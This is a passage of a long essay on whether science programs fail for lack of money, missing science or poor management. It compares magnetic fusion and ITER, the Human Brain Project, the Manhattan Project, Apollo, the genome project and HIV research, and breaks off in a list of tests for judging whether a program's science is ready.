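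The 1976 planners' dates for fusion assumed budgets that never arrived, so the common joke that fusion is always 30 years away is unfair as a criticism of them. They warned that at the pace of program I, a practical reactor might never be built. But the plan might also have failed with full funding.

### What physicists had yet to learn

The planners knew that some of the physics was missing. They listed 21 areas that needed work before anyone could build a demonstration reactor. The first was scaling, meaning how confinement changes as plasmas get larger and hotter. Tokamaks at the time reached electron temperatures of 1 to 2 keV, and a reactor needed about 10. Theory predicted that heat would leak differently somewhere above the tested range.

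An electric current heats the plasma at first, but a hotter plasma has less electrical resistance, so this method becomes less effective as the temperature rises. Laboratories therefore added radio waves and beams of fast atoms. By the early 1980s they had found that confinement got worse as the heating increased, with the confinement time falling roughly as the inverse square root of the heating power.

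Under this rule, quadrupling the heating power halves the confinement time. The heat stored in a plasma equals the heating power times the confinement time, so it only doubles. The triple product is proportional to the stored heat times the confinement time, so it doesn't change. Buying more heaters would therefore not be enough to reach a reactor's triple product. Physicists needed a larger plasma, a larger current or a stronger magnetic field, all of which are expensive.

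In 1982 a team at ASDEX, a medium-sized German tokamak, found that above a certain heating power, the edge of the plasma suddenly became less turbulent and the confinement time roughly doubled. At a given heating power, doubling the confinement time quadruples the triple product. Physicists call this state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode. Nobody had planned the discovery, and it became the basis for ITER's design.

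*Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers could not reliably predict how much heating a plasma needs to enter H-mode until a Swiss group published a new model this year. For more than four decades, engineers relied on patterns in data from earlier machines. Those patterns were enough to design a reactor, but they left more doubt about how a much larger machine would behave.

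Another advance came from outside fusion. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich discovered a new family of superconductors that work at much higher temperatures than the old ones and can carry large currents in much stronger fields. Manufacturers then spent decades learning to make them into long, reliable tape. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, tested a large magnet made from this tape at 20 tesla, nearly four times the field at the center of ITER's plasma.

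### Which of these would money have hastened?

With more money, researchers would almost certainly have discovered the confinement problem sooner. Program III called for upgrading existing machines mainly by adding heating power, and the problem appeared when researchers did that.

The effect of a larger budget on H-mode is harder to judge. ASDEX had a divertor, which uses extra magnetic fields to steer escaping particles away from the walls and into pumps. The American plan already included a divertor machine at Princeton, due to start in 1978. More money might have brought the discovery forward by a year or two, but nobody could have scheduled it.

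The new superconductors are the weakest evidence that a bigger budget would have sped up fusion. In 1976 a fusion manager would have had no reason to pay for the obscure ceramics research that led to them. But once superconducting tape existed, a better-funded program could have bought it in bulk, which might have brought the price down sooner.

Under program III, officials would have judged the tokamak's physics in 1979 and begun the next large reactor the same year, for completion in 1985. They would have chosen a design before they understood the confinement problem and three years before anyone saw H-mode. If the physics looked poor in 1979, the plan was to wait for more results and reassess in 1982. But officials in a hurry would have been tempted to go ahead, and the first version of the machine would probably have fallen short.

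TFTR's results support this. It was the one large US tokamak from the plan that Congress paid for, so its results reflect the physics more than the budget. In 1976 the planners expected it to cost $228 million. By 1983 the price was $314 million and the Department of Energy hoped for breakeven in 1986, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. TFTR's best Q was 0.28, in 1994. Dean describes it, JET and a Japanese machine as having reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, which is generous. TFTR did eventually beat the plan's targets for temperature and for density times confinement time.

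The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000, Rowberg noted, the European and Japanese programs were both considerably larger than the American one. They didn't reach breakeven with a tokamak either. American budget cuts can't explain that, although no other government funded anything like program III.

The laser program is a better comparison because it got its machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), which cost $3.5 billion and was finished in 2009. The Department of Energy paid for NIF from its weapons budget, partly because small fusion explosions help scientists study nuclear weapons without testing them. Dean reported in 2004 that the laboratory aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010.

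Ignition took until 2022. In September 2013 the laser delivered 1.8 megajoules and the fuel released 0.014. In December 2022, with a slightly larger pulse, the fuel released more than 200 times as much. The extra laser energy helped, but most of the improvement came from better targets and better control of how the fuel imploded. NIF's laser did roughly what its builders had promised, but the pellets did not behave as the computer models had predicted. So for most of those 12 years the laser program lacked knowledge that it could get only by having the machine.

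A fully funded magnetic program might well have gone the same way. Its physicists would have had a large tokamak by the late 1980s, been disappointed by it at first, and had the chance to find out why. Dean argues that if Congress had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a burning-plasma experiment proposed in the 1980s, magnetic fusion would probably have ignited by 2004. That may be optimistic, but the machine would have shown whether a tokamak could ignite, and physicists still don't have one that can test this.

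A shortage of money seems to be the main reason nobody had a magnetically confined burning plasma by 2000. It is a much weaker explanation for the lack of a power plant, because a demonstration reactor in 1998 would have depended on making several discoveries on time and on materials that the planners admitted somebody might still have to invent.

### Why ITER is late

Unlike NIF, ITER has never contained a plasma, so its own experiments can't have delayed it. Physics did cause problems earlier, while ITER was being designed.

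In 1990 ITER's designers wanted a machine that would produce about 1,000 megawatts of fusion power. The members were due to decide on construction in 1998, but by then new theories of turbulence suggested that the plasma might leak heat faster than the designers had assumed. Rowberg lists both these doubts and money among the reasons the members postponed the decision. They then ordered the present design, which is smaller and cheaper and should produce half as much power. It no longer aims at ignition, where the plasma needs no outside heating.

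The members spent the next few years mostly on diplomacy. In 2004 they were still choosing between a site in France and one in Japan. They settled on France in 2005, and the treaty took effect in 2007.

The way the members share the work has caused many of the delays since then. The European Union covers about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members about 9 percent, mostly by supplying finished parts. This lets each government spend its contribution at home and give its own companies experience with fusion technology. But the central organization in France has to fit together parts from suppliers that it didn't choose and can't easily replace. For example, five of the reactor vessel's nine segments come from Europe and four from South Korea.

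This became a serious problem in 2022, when engineers found that the edges of some vessel segments didn't match closely enough for robots to weld them together. They also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which help keep the magnets cold. Workers had to lift out a segment they had already installed. The French nuclear regulator had separately held up assembly over safety questions, and the pandemic had slowed factories in several countries.

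The schedule slipped in stages. In 2016, the year construction was originally due to end, the members moved the first plasma to 2025 and the use of deuterium and tritium to 2035. The 2024 schedule delayed the start to 2034 and the tritium experiments to 2039. The nine-year slip in the start overstates the latest delay, because the plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test in an incomplete machine, whereas the machine planned for 2034 will be ready for real experiments. The date for deuterium and tritium, which matters more for the goal, slipped by four years.

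Physics and safety influenced the latest schedule. The members decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic and wears away faster, and planned more time to learn how the plasma behaves next to the new wall. Nearly all the other delay since 2007 came from management, manufacturing and regulation. Assembly has gone better since the members adopted the 2024 schedule.

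A single government could probably have built ITER faster, but the members shared the project because none of them wanted to pay for it alone, as Rowberg noted of large fusion machines in general. So the shortage of money indirectly caused some of the management trouble.

### Private companies, materials and tritium

Investors are now paying for some of the machines that governments wouldn't build. The closest rival to ITER is SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts with the new superconducting magnets. Wurzel and Hsu list both machines at a temperature of 20 keV. SPARC's plasma would be four times as dense as ITER's and would hold its heat for about a fifth as long (0.77 seconds compared with 3.7), so their triple products would be fairly close. SPARC's official goal is a Q of 2, though its designers expect to do better.

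SPARC's expected results have slipped too, to 2027 in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables from an earlier date in their first edition. If SPARC works, it could produce the first magnetically confined plasma to pass breakeven, more than a decade before ITER gets its tritium. It would also show how much the stronger magnets helped, because nobody could have expected the same performance from such a small machine built with ITER's superconductors.

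Other companies are further behind on the usual measures. The best triple product from a private company in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables came from the British firm Tokamak Energy and was less than 1 percent of TFTR's record. Many companies have chosen designs with weaker results so far because they hope these will make cheaper power plants.

In August 2026, the company Fuse announced the highest neutron yield by any commercial fusion company, 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from deuterium-tritium fusion, the shot would have released less than 4 joules of fusion energy. NIF's best shot released more than two million times as much. Private companies are planning larger machines. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque the same month and signed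 a cooperation agreement with the US nuclear weapons agency, according to NNSA (2026).

Even with a high Q, each of these companies would need reactor materials that can survive the fast neutrons escaping from the plasma. These neutrons knock atoms out of place in the reactor's walls and create helium inside the metal, which can swell and turn brittle over time. In 1976 the planners assigned one of their research groups to find a way to "develop (or invent)" such materials. They wanted two small neutron sources for early tests and a $500 million reactor for testing materials and engineering.

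The government never built that reactor. By 2004, Dean called the engineering side of the US program "a skeleton of what it once was". Researchers still haven't exposed materials to fusion neutrons at the doses a power plant's inner wall would receive over its life. The case for blaming a lack of money is strongest here, because planners had identified the work and estimated its cost, and much of it didn't depend on a breakthrough in plasma physics. More funding could have paid for the tests, though the materials might still have failed them.

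Tritium is the other large gap. It decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant with ITER's planned fusion power, running continuously, would burn about 28 kilograms a year. That is roughly the world's entire civilian stock, most of which comes from Canadian nuclear reactors.

Power plants will have to make their own tritium. The usual idea is to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a plant that lost even a few neutrons would slowly run out of fuel. Designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when a fast one strikes. The plant also has to recover the tritium quickly, since most of the fuel passes through the plasma without burning.

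Nobody has yet run a complete breeding blanket around a fusion plasma. ITER will test only small sections of blanket and will get its tritium from outside. Companies that want to sell electricity in the 2030s will have to make a full blanket work before ITER's first experiments with tritium.

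## Did the Human Brain Project fail on its science or its management?

Fusion physicists could calculate the conditions their fuel had to reach before anyone built a reactor. Neuroscientists have no comparable theory of how a brain works, but Henry Markram, who founded the Human Brain Project, didn't think he had to wait for one. He planned to simulate the brain cell by cell on a supercomputer and learn from the simulation. His project is a good case for separating problems of science from problems of management, because it replaced its leaders after 16 months and then ran for more than eight years.

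### The promise and the money

The plan grew out of the Blue Brain Project, which Markram started with IBM in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. That project aimed to simulate a small column of a rat's neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain. In 2009 he announced that he wanted to simulate a whole brain, and he later said the Human Brain Project could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

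In 2010 the European Commission invited proposals for "flagships", ten-year research projects of about €1 billion each. In January 2013 it chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, thought the Human Brain Project might not have won without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", according to Scientific American.

Frégnac and Laurent (2014) recalled in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that they and other neuroscientists joined the project despite disagreeing with some of its promises, because they didn't expect such an opportunity to come again.

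The €1 billion was never a firm commitment. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the Commission planned to pay about €430 million, and that scientists around Europe had to raise most of the rest from national agencies and other sources. The project finally received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. The EU therefore provided nearly what it had planned, but other funders provided about €200 million instead of well over €500 million. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to become partners. The quarrel over the project's direction probably made the shortfall worse, since hundreds of scientists pledged not to apply for partner funding.

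### Building a piece of brain from the bottom up

A bottom-up simulation starts with individual cells and tries to get the behavior of the whole from the behavior of the parts. The fullest early example came from Blue Brain. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modeled about 0.3 cubic millimeters of cortex from two-week-old rats, in the area that handles sensation from the hind legs. They worked in five steps:

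1. **Cell types.** The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and traced the full shapes of 1,009 of them. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape.
2. **Positions.** They measured the thickness of each layer of cortex and how densely neurons fill it. Software then placed about 31,000 neurons in a virtual block, choosing a suitable shape for each position.
3. **Connections.** A neuron sends signals along its axon, and other neurons receive them, mostly on branches called dendrites, at junctions called synapses. In the virtual block, axons came close enough to dendrites to form a synapse at about 640 million points. That was far too many, so the software removed most of them, using rules drawn from real connections, and kept about 37 million.
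4. **Electrical models.** Neurons fire when channels in their membranes let charged particles through. The team gave the virtual neurons up to 13 kinds of channel, and software adjusted the amounts until each neuron fired like the real ones. They then tried different stimuli and kept the roughly 40 percent of models that still behaved realistically.
5. **Synapse models.** Finally they set how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron, and whether the effect grows or fades when signals repeat.

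Much of the information these steps required did not exist. The model had 1,941 types of connection between neurons of different shapes. The team calibrated synapse strengths against measurements of nine types, gave most of the others an average for their broad class, and checked the results against measurements of ten more types. The predictions were useful but rough, with a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements.

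Nobody had mapped which neurons in this tissue connect, so the software had to infer the connections too. Neurons outside the block would have formed about 80 percent of its synapses, and the team replaced most of their input with a steady artificial current. The team also left out the brain's supporting cells, its blood supply, the chemicals that change its overall state, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that allow a brain to learn.

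Markram argued that researchers could estimate missing data because biological facts constrain one another. For example, if they know the length of a dendrite and the usual spacing of its synapses, they can estimate how many synapses it has without counting them. He doubted that experiments alone could ever measure everything. The method is reasonable, but when researchers have only a few measurements, many different models can fit them.

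The measurements also seem to have come in slowly. A large proportion of the data in the 2015 paper dated from experiments in Israel between 1996 and 2002. The paper's largest simulation joined seven blocks, or about 220,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Markram's 2012 chart had dated a million-neuron model to 2011.

### What the rat model could and could not show

The model did make a prediction that an experiment confirmed. Scientists usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice the calcium of the fluid in a living brain. The virtual neurons fired together in slow bursts at the higher calcium level but irregularly at the lower one. The team then changed the calcium around real slices and saw the same two patterns. The model also implied that a dozen earlier studies had counted too few neurons, and new counts supported this.

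These successes are limited evidence about the model's details. As Markram and colleagues acknowledged, theorists had already shown with much simpler models that changing the balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them can switch a network from one state to another. Many different settings could also produce the same rhythm, just as many combinations of sales and costs could leave a shop with the same profit.

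The model also had no task to perform. Nobody knows exactly what a block of cortex does for a rat, so nobody could check whether the simulated block was doing it. The team could count neurons and compare firing patterns, but they could not measure how close they were to a working brain.

### The revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project's first plan partly addressed this problem. According to Nature's *Head start* (2013), a subproject on human thinking would guide how the simulation processed data, which came mostly from mice. But in 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee dropped that subproject and its 18 laboratories from the plan for the next phase.

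On July 7, 2014, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They argued that the project's approach was too narrow and its leaders too closed to other views, and asked the Commission to review both the science and the management before renewing it. If a review couldn't fix the problems, they wanted the money to go to ordinary grants for individual scientists. By September more than 750 people had signed, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October for discovering how the brain tracks location.

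Markram called the criticism premature and compared it to the early opposition to the Human Genome Project, BBC News reported in *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological obstacles. They thought that Markram had neither a map of the connections between neurons nor precise hypotheses to test, and that large simulations made little sense without both.

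The critics' complaints about governance would have applied even if the science had been sound. The Commission had given most of the power over a huge public project to three scientists, two of them from the institute that coordinated it. The three could decide which outside scientists joined, even those who brought their own money. The graphene flagship, which caused little controversy, had by contrast put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board.

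| Objection | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No map of the brain's wiring to guide a simulation | Scientific | The project made detailed atlases, but nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain |
| No clear hypotheses to test | Scientific | Researchers built models for particular problems, such as epilepsy; critics still saw no central question |
| Leaders cut research on thinking and behavior | Both | The project restored it |
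| Three people held too much power | Governance | A larger board replaced them |
| Leaders controlled outsiders' access | Governance | The project held open competitions for some of its funds |

The project's board agreed to mediation in September 2014. The mediation committee had 27 members, some from inside the project, and its chairman, Wolfgang Marquardt, came from the Jülich research center, one of the project's main partners. Scientific American reported that all but two members sided with the critics almost point by point. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the protest letter, because several members had reasons to defend the project.

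In their March 2015 report, the mediators recommended that the project choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available and divide the planned simulation into smaller pieces (Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project*, 2015). Reviewers working for the Commission reached a similar view that month and told the project's leaders to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations" (The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*).

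### From a simulated brain to a set of tools

After the board disbanded the executive committee in February 2015, the top management kept changing until 2020. Katrin Amunts of Jülich, a specialist in mapping the human brain, became scientific director in 2016.

The project's goal also changed. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms for work such as simulation, data analysis and robotics, and it later combined them into EBRAINS, which had about 8,500 users by September 2023. In early 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the competition and awarded the money for 2024 to 2026.

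The best-known product is an atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into sections a fiftieth of a millimeter thick, stained the cell bodies and mapped more than 200 areas by differences in how the cells are arranged. Because brains vary, the atlas gives the probability that a spot belongs to a particular area.

The work closest to medical use is a model for epilepsy surgery. It simulates the average activity of each brain region with a few equations, rather than simulating individual cells, and takes the connections between regions from scans of the patient. Doctors can then simulate a seizure and estimate where it starts. A French trial recruited 356 patients to test whether this improves surgery, and its results were still pending in mid-2024. If the method works, it will be a success for brain simulation, but not for Markram's plan to build a brain from its cells.

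### Two verdicts on the ten years

Five outside experts appointed by the European Commission reached the favorable verdict. They were not new to the project, since all five had already taken part in its regular reviews, and the people they interviewed included Amunts and other project leaders. This doesn't mean their verdict was wrong.

The goal the panel used to judge the project matters more. The panel described the project's specific objective as building a shared computing infrastructure for brain research, which the project had clearly done. The original proposal included that infrastructure but also stated the hope "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The panel quoted this line in its history of the project but left it out of its conclusions. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, but the panel's main examples were counts of institutions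 that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. The panel warned that the user figures might include people who had logged in only once.

The critics judged the project by what people learned from it about the brain. Yves Frégnac, who had remained a member, told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

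The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The panel praised the project's simulations but found its work on brain-inspired AI fragmented and its robotics research only partly connected to its models of the brain. It also acknowledged that scientists still don't fully understand the human brain. John Ngai, who directs the rival American program, thought EBRAINS was valuable and defended gathering data without a grand hypothesis. The project can reasonably claim credit for useful tools, but they don't fulfill the promise that helped it win its funding.

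### Was it the science or the management?

Bad management drove away scientists the project needed, took up much of its first two years and probably cost it partner funding. It may also explain why the later work was so scattered, although neuroscience was fragmented before the project began.

But better managers could not have delivered a simulated human brain by 2023. Blue Brain is a better test of this than the flagship's change of leaders, because the new leaders stopped trying to build one. Markram kept running Blue Brain with separate Swiss funding, away from the flagship's politics, until it ended in December 2024. By then its largest detailed model of rat cortex had about 4.2 million neurons, roughly one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Markram led both projects, so his judgment could explain why both fell short, but nobody else has simulated a human brain from measured cells and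 connections either.

The funding shortfall doesn't explain the failure any better. The full €1 billion could have paid for more staff and computer time, but not for a wiring diagram of the human brain, because nobody had a practical way of making one. Markram and his colleagues needed data that did not exist, and they underestimated how much this mattered.

### Measuring first

The United States announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, and the NIH requested $4.5 billion for it over 12 years. According to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), the American project, unlike the European one, had no single central model. It concentrated on better tools for recording and mapping the brain.

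It helped pay for connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a piece of nervous tissue. Researchers cut the tissue into thousands of extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. AI software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome. Researchers have a good measure of progress in how much of the tissue they have imaged, traced and corrected.

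In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Its researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what each neuron responds to with what it connects to. People have corrected only a small share of the axons, so the wiring is still partly provisional.

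Markram's software placed synapses mainly according to the shapes and positions of neurons. The MICrONS team found that, in mice, neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches come to each other. A model built from shape and position alone would miss that preference, which may be essential to how the cortex works.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Europeans, because the Americans had more money and never promised a simulated brain. The BRAIN Initiative also deserves only part of the credit. A private institute had made the images of the fly's brain, and much of the money for MICrONS came from a research agency of the US intelligence services. That agency ran MICrONS as a directed program with a definite target, one cubic millimeter, so central direction was not itself the problem. The agency also hoped that the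 results would improve machine learning, but the program seems to have succeeded much less at that.

### Brain simulation in late 2026

The fly connectome quickly led to the kind of simulation Markram had wanted, on a much smaller scale. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues used it to model the whole fly brain with very simple neurons. When they activated the virtual neurons that detect sugar, the model predicted which other neurons a fly needs in order to start feeding, and experiments on live flies supported the predictions. So Markram was partly right that researchers can learn from a copy of a brain they don't yet understand. But this copy used measured wiring and left out most of the electrical detail his team had worked to add.

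A wiring diagram still isn't enough to simulate an animal. Biologists published the connections of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet simulated its full range of behavior. The diagram shows where the synapses are, but it gives only rough clues to their strength and leaves out many of the chemical signals that change how neurons respond.

Computers are now much less of an obstacle than they were in 2013. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported running a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. They estimated its connections from brain scans, which can't show individual synapses. In November 2025 an American and Japanese team ran a more detailed model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku.

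The computing power that Markram's chart called for to simulate a human brain arrived about a year late. A simulation would also need a map of the brain's wiring, which is still missing. MICrONS took about nine years to map a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

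## Can anyone tell beforehand that the science is ready?

People now tend to describe the atomic bomb as engineering and cancer as unsolved science, but they know how both programs turned out. Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb, remembered it as "mostly engineering", as Ashutosh Jogalekar quotes him in Scientific American. Wellerstein considers the project a gamble and argues that the bomb seems inevitable only because it worked.

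If people call a program engineering because it succeeded and unsolved science because it failed, the view that money can't replace missing science is true by definition and can't help anyone choose the next program.

What experts wrote before they knew the outcome is the best evidence of whether a sponsor could have judged the science at the start. Their statements about what they didn't know are more useful than their confidence, which is a poor guide on its own because the cancer panel of 1970 and Henry Markram were confident too.

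### What physicists knew about the bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, experiments by the spring of 1940 had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, but they were even further from disproving it. In 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led a review of the work, still thought new results might show that a vigorous effort was no longer justified (Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*).

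American opinion changed that summer. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a British committee concluded that a bomb could work with fast neutrons if its uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, was pure enough. On November 6, a National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee chaired by Compton unanimously agreed and called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction" could be.

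They were also precise about what they didn't know. They estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The range was wide because nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it. They thought the exact figure mattered little, since a larger bomb would also do more damage. They named two uranium separation methods that looked adequate, and expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

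The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three years and nine months later contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The committee's cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected the separation plant to cost up to $100 million and the rest about $30 million, but the total was $2 billion, partly because the project also made plutonium. The centrifuge, one of the two recommended separation methods, was not used to make the bomb.

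Plutonium caused the worst scientific surprise. The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of material into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from their reactors split spontaneously so often that a plutonium bomb of this kind would blow itself apart too early. They had to develop implosion instead, squeezing a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, and nobody had done anything like it before.

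The 1941 committee had already described this danger for uranium and tried to calculate how quickly the pieces would have to come together. So the physicists understood the principle but did not have the measurement for plutonium. They also had a uranium design that didn't depend on solving the problem, and they trusted it enough to use it without a full test.

Wellerstein and Jogalekar can therefore both be right. By mid-December 1942 physicists knew how a bomb would work, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had just produced the first controlled chain reaction, but nobody knew whether industry could make enough material before the war ended.

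### What NASA knew about the moon

In February 1961 George Low, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program, sent his superiors a plan for a moon landing. The plan appears in *Project Apollo*, a collection of documents from the period. Low's group wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required", but warned that they could not foresee every major problem.

Weightlessness and radiation worried them most. No one had been weightless for more than about a minute, and particles from a large solar flare might require more shielding than a spacecraft could carry. They also had to find out what the moon's surface was like before they could design landing gear. For each question, they listed flights or experiments that should answer it before anyone built the hardware. They had fallbacks too. If people couldn't tolerate weightlessness, the spacecraft could provide artificial gravity,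 and if shielding was too heavy, astronauts might avoid flying when flares were likely.

The group also had a good measure of progress, the weight a rocket could send beyond the earth's gravity. In 1961 that was about 750 pounds. A landing would take 60,000 to 80,000 pounds, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, so NASA needed an improvement of roughly 80 to 100 times. Engineers knew that larger engines would close the gap.

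Low's group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The group estimated the cost at $7 billion. Within about two months, NASA's new head was telling Congress it would be $20 billion to $40 billion, and the program eventually cost about $25 billion.

Their choice of routes was less successful. They proposed either refueling a spacecraft in earth orbit, using six or seven rockets, or flying straight to the moon on one enormous rocket. In 1962 NASA chose instead to leave the main ship in orbit around the moon and send down a small lander. A NASA monograph credits the engineer John Houbolt with shaping the debate by campaigning for this method. Low's routes might also have worked, but probably later or at greater cost.

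Scientists outside NASA were more doubtful. A month before Low sent his plan, President-elect Kennedy received the Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961). The editors of NASA's document collection say it reflected widespread skepticism among leading scientists about the value, "and even the feasibility", of human spaceflight.

Low insisted that his plan was not a crash program, because NASA would commit as little money as possible at each stage until it had the information it needed for the next. In May 1961, Kennedy gave the plan a deadline. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the earth and shown that a person could survive at least a short time in space.

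### The genome as a well-chosen goal

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Biologists had been able to read DNA reliably since 1977, and by 1984 they had read a virus with about 170,000 letters. The human genome was more than 17,000 times as long, so biologists needed faster machines and cheaper methods, but they didn't need to discover what DNA was or how to read it.

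Scientists on the Human Genome Project could track how many letters of DNA they had read and how much each cost. Many biologists opposed the project at first, mainly because they thought it would be dull or would take money from better research. The project's scientists announced in April 2003 that they had finished two years early, although about 8 percent of the genome was too repetitive to read until better methods arrived.

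Wellerstein points out that reaching the goal was of little direct use, and the benefits came from the new tools and what people did with them. That helped the project succeed. Its supporters also talked about curing diseases, and if Congress had made cures the official goal, people might now discuss the project the way they discuss the War on Cancer.

### HIV drugs and the HIV vaccine

In these three programs, the experts understood the main principles before the largest sums arrived. Research on HIV treatment started with much less knowledge. Scientists isolated the virus in 1983 and had shown by mid-1984 that it caused AIDS. HIV is a retrovirus, like the chicken virus that Varmus and Bishop studied. Scientists had found the first human retroviruses only a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's *AIDS in 1988* (1988).

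Samuel Broder, who led the National Cancer Institute's early search for drugs, met what he called "a curious belief that nothing would work". In a 1997 NIH interview (*Broder, Samuel (1997 A)*), he said colleagues had warned him that he was making a bad career move. He thought bureaucrats left his laboratory alone partly because they expected the project to fail quickly.

His colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya developed a test that used human cells that die on contact with the virus. Any drug that kept them alive was worth studying further. AZT, which a chemist had made in the 1960s as a possible cancer drug, kept them alive by blocking the enzyme that the virus uses to copy its genes. Broder's team first gave it to patients in July 1985. In the first randomized trial, one of the 145 people taking AZT died within 24 weeks, compared with 19 of the 137 taking a placebo (*When to start antiretroviral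 treatment?*).

By 1986, scientists at the National Institutes of Health had identified several points at which a drug might stop HIV, according to an NIH history. But the virus soon became resistant to AZT, and treatment research seemed to be "going backwards" for most of the early 1990s, according to the Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20*. A sponsor who judged the field in 1993 might well have concluded that the science was not ready.

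*Antiretroviral treatment regardless of CD4 count* lists three advances that came together in 1996: a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, evidence that drugs worked much better in combination, and a way to measure how much virus was in a patient's blood. Deaths fell dramatically. Doctors still couldn't cure HIV, but people who kept taking the drugs could expect to live almost as long as anyone else.

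Scientists were trying to develop an HIV vaccine during the same years. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. The Gay & Lesbian Review's *Thirty Years of HIV Research* (2014) notes that she was right in a narrow sense, because a French researcher began testing a vaccine in 1986. But de Miguel reported this year, in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*, that no HIV vaccine has yet protected people in a large trial.

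HIV drugs and vaccines make a useful comparison because scientists started on both at the same time, against the same virus and often in the same institutions. Experts at the time saw little difference in how far off the two were. In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, thought that a vaccine was at least five years away and probably more, and that safe, effective drugs might also take at least five years (*Confronting AIDS*, National Academies Press).

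The two groups of scientists differed most in how quickly they could learn from failure. Broder's laboratory could screen a drug on infected cells, then watch for changes in patients' immune cells. According to Zhang Jiaxin's *攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, vaccine researchers long didn't know which immune response they were trying to produce and had to run repeated large trials to find out. Other explanations are possible. Companies probably expected to earn more from drugs that people take for life, and a vaccine may be the harder problem because the virus changes so fast.

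Vaccine researchers now have a better target, antibodies that block many strains of the virus. This year several teams produced them in monkeys, and in small human trials nearly all participants made early forms of them. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine prevents infection to be at least five years away. One purpose of the trial she proposes is to check whether these antibodies predict protection. If they do, the field will have a reliable way to measure its progress, more than 40 years after it began.

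### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions a sponsor could ask at the start. The questions are not an established method, though the second is close to Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about clear criteria.

1. Does anyone know that the goal is possible? The best evidence is an example that already exists, followed by a calculation from well-tested theory.
2. Is there a progress measure that people can use during the program?
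3. Can researchers list the candidate routes and the problems that each would have to solve?
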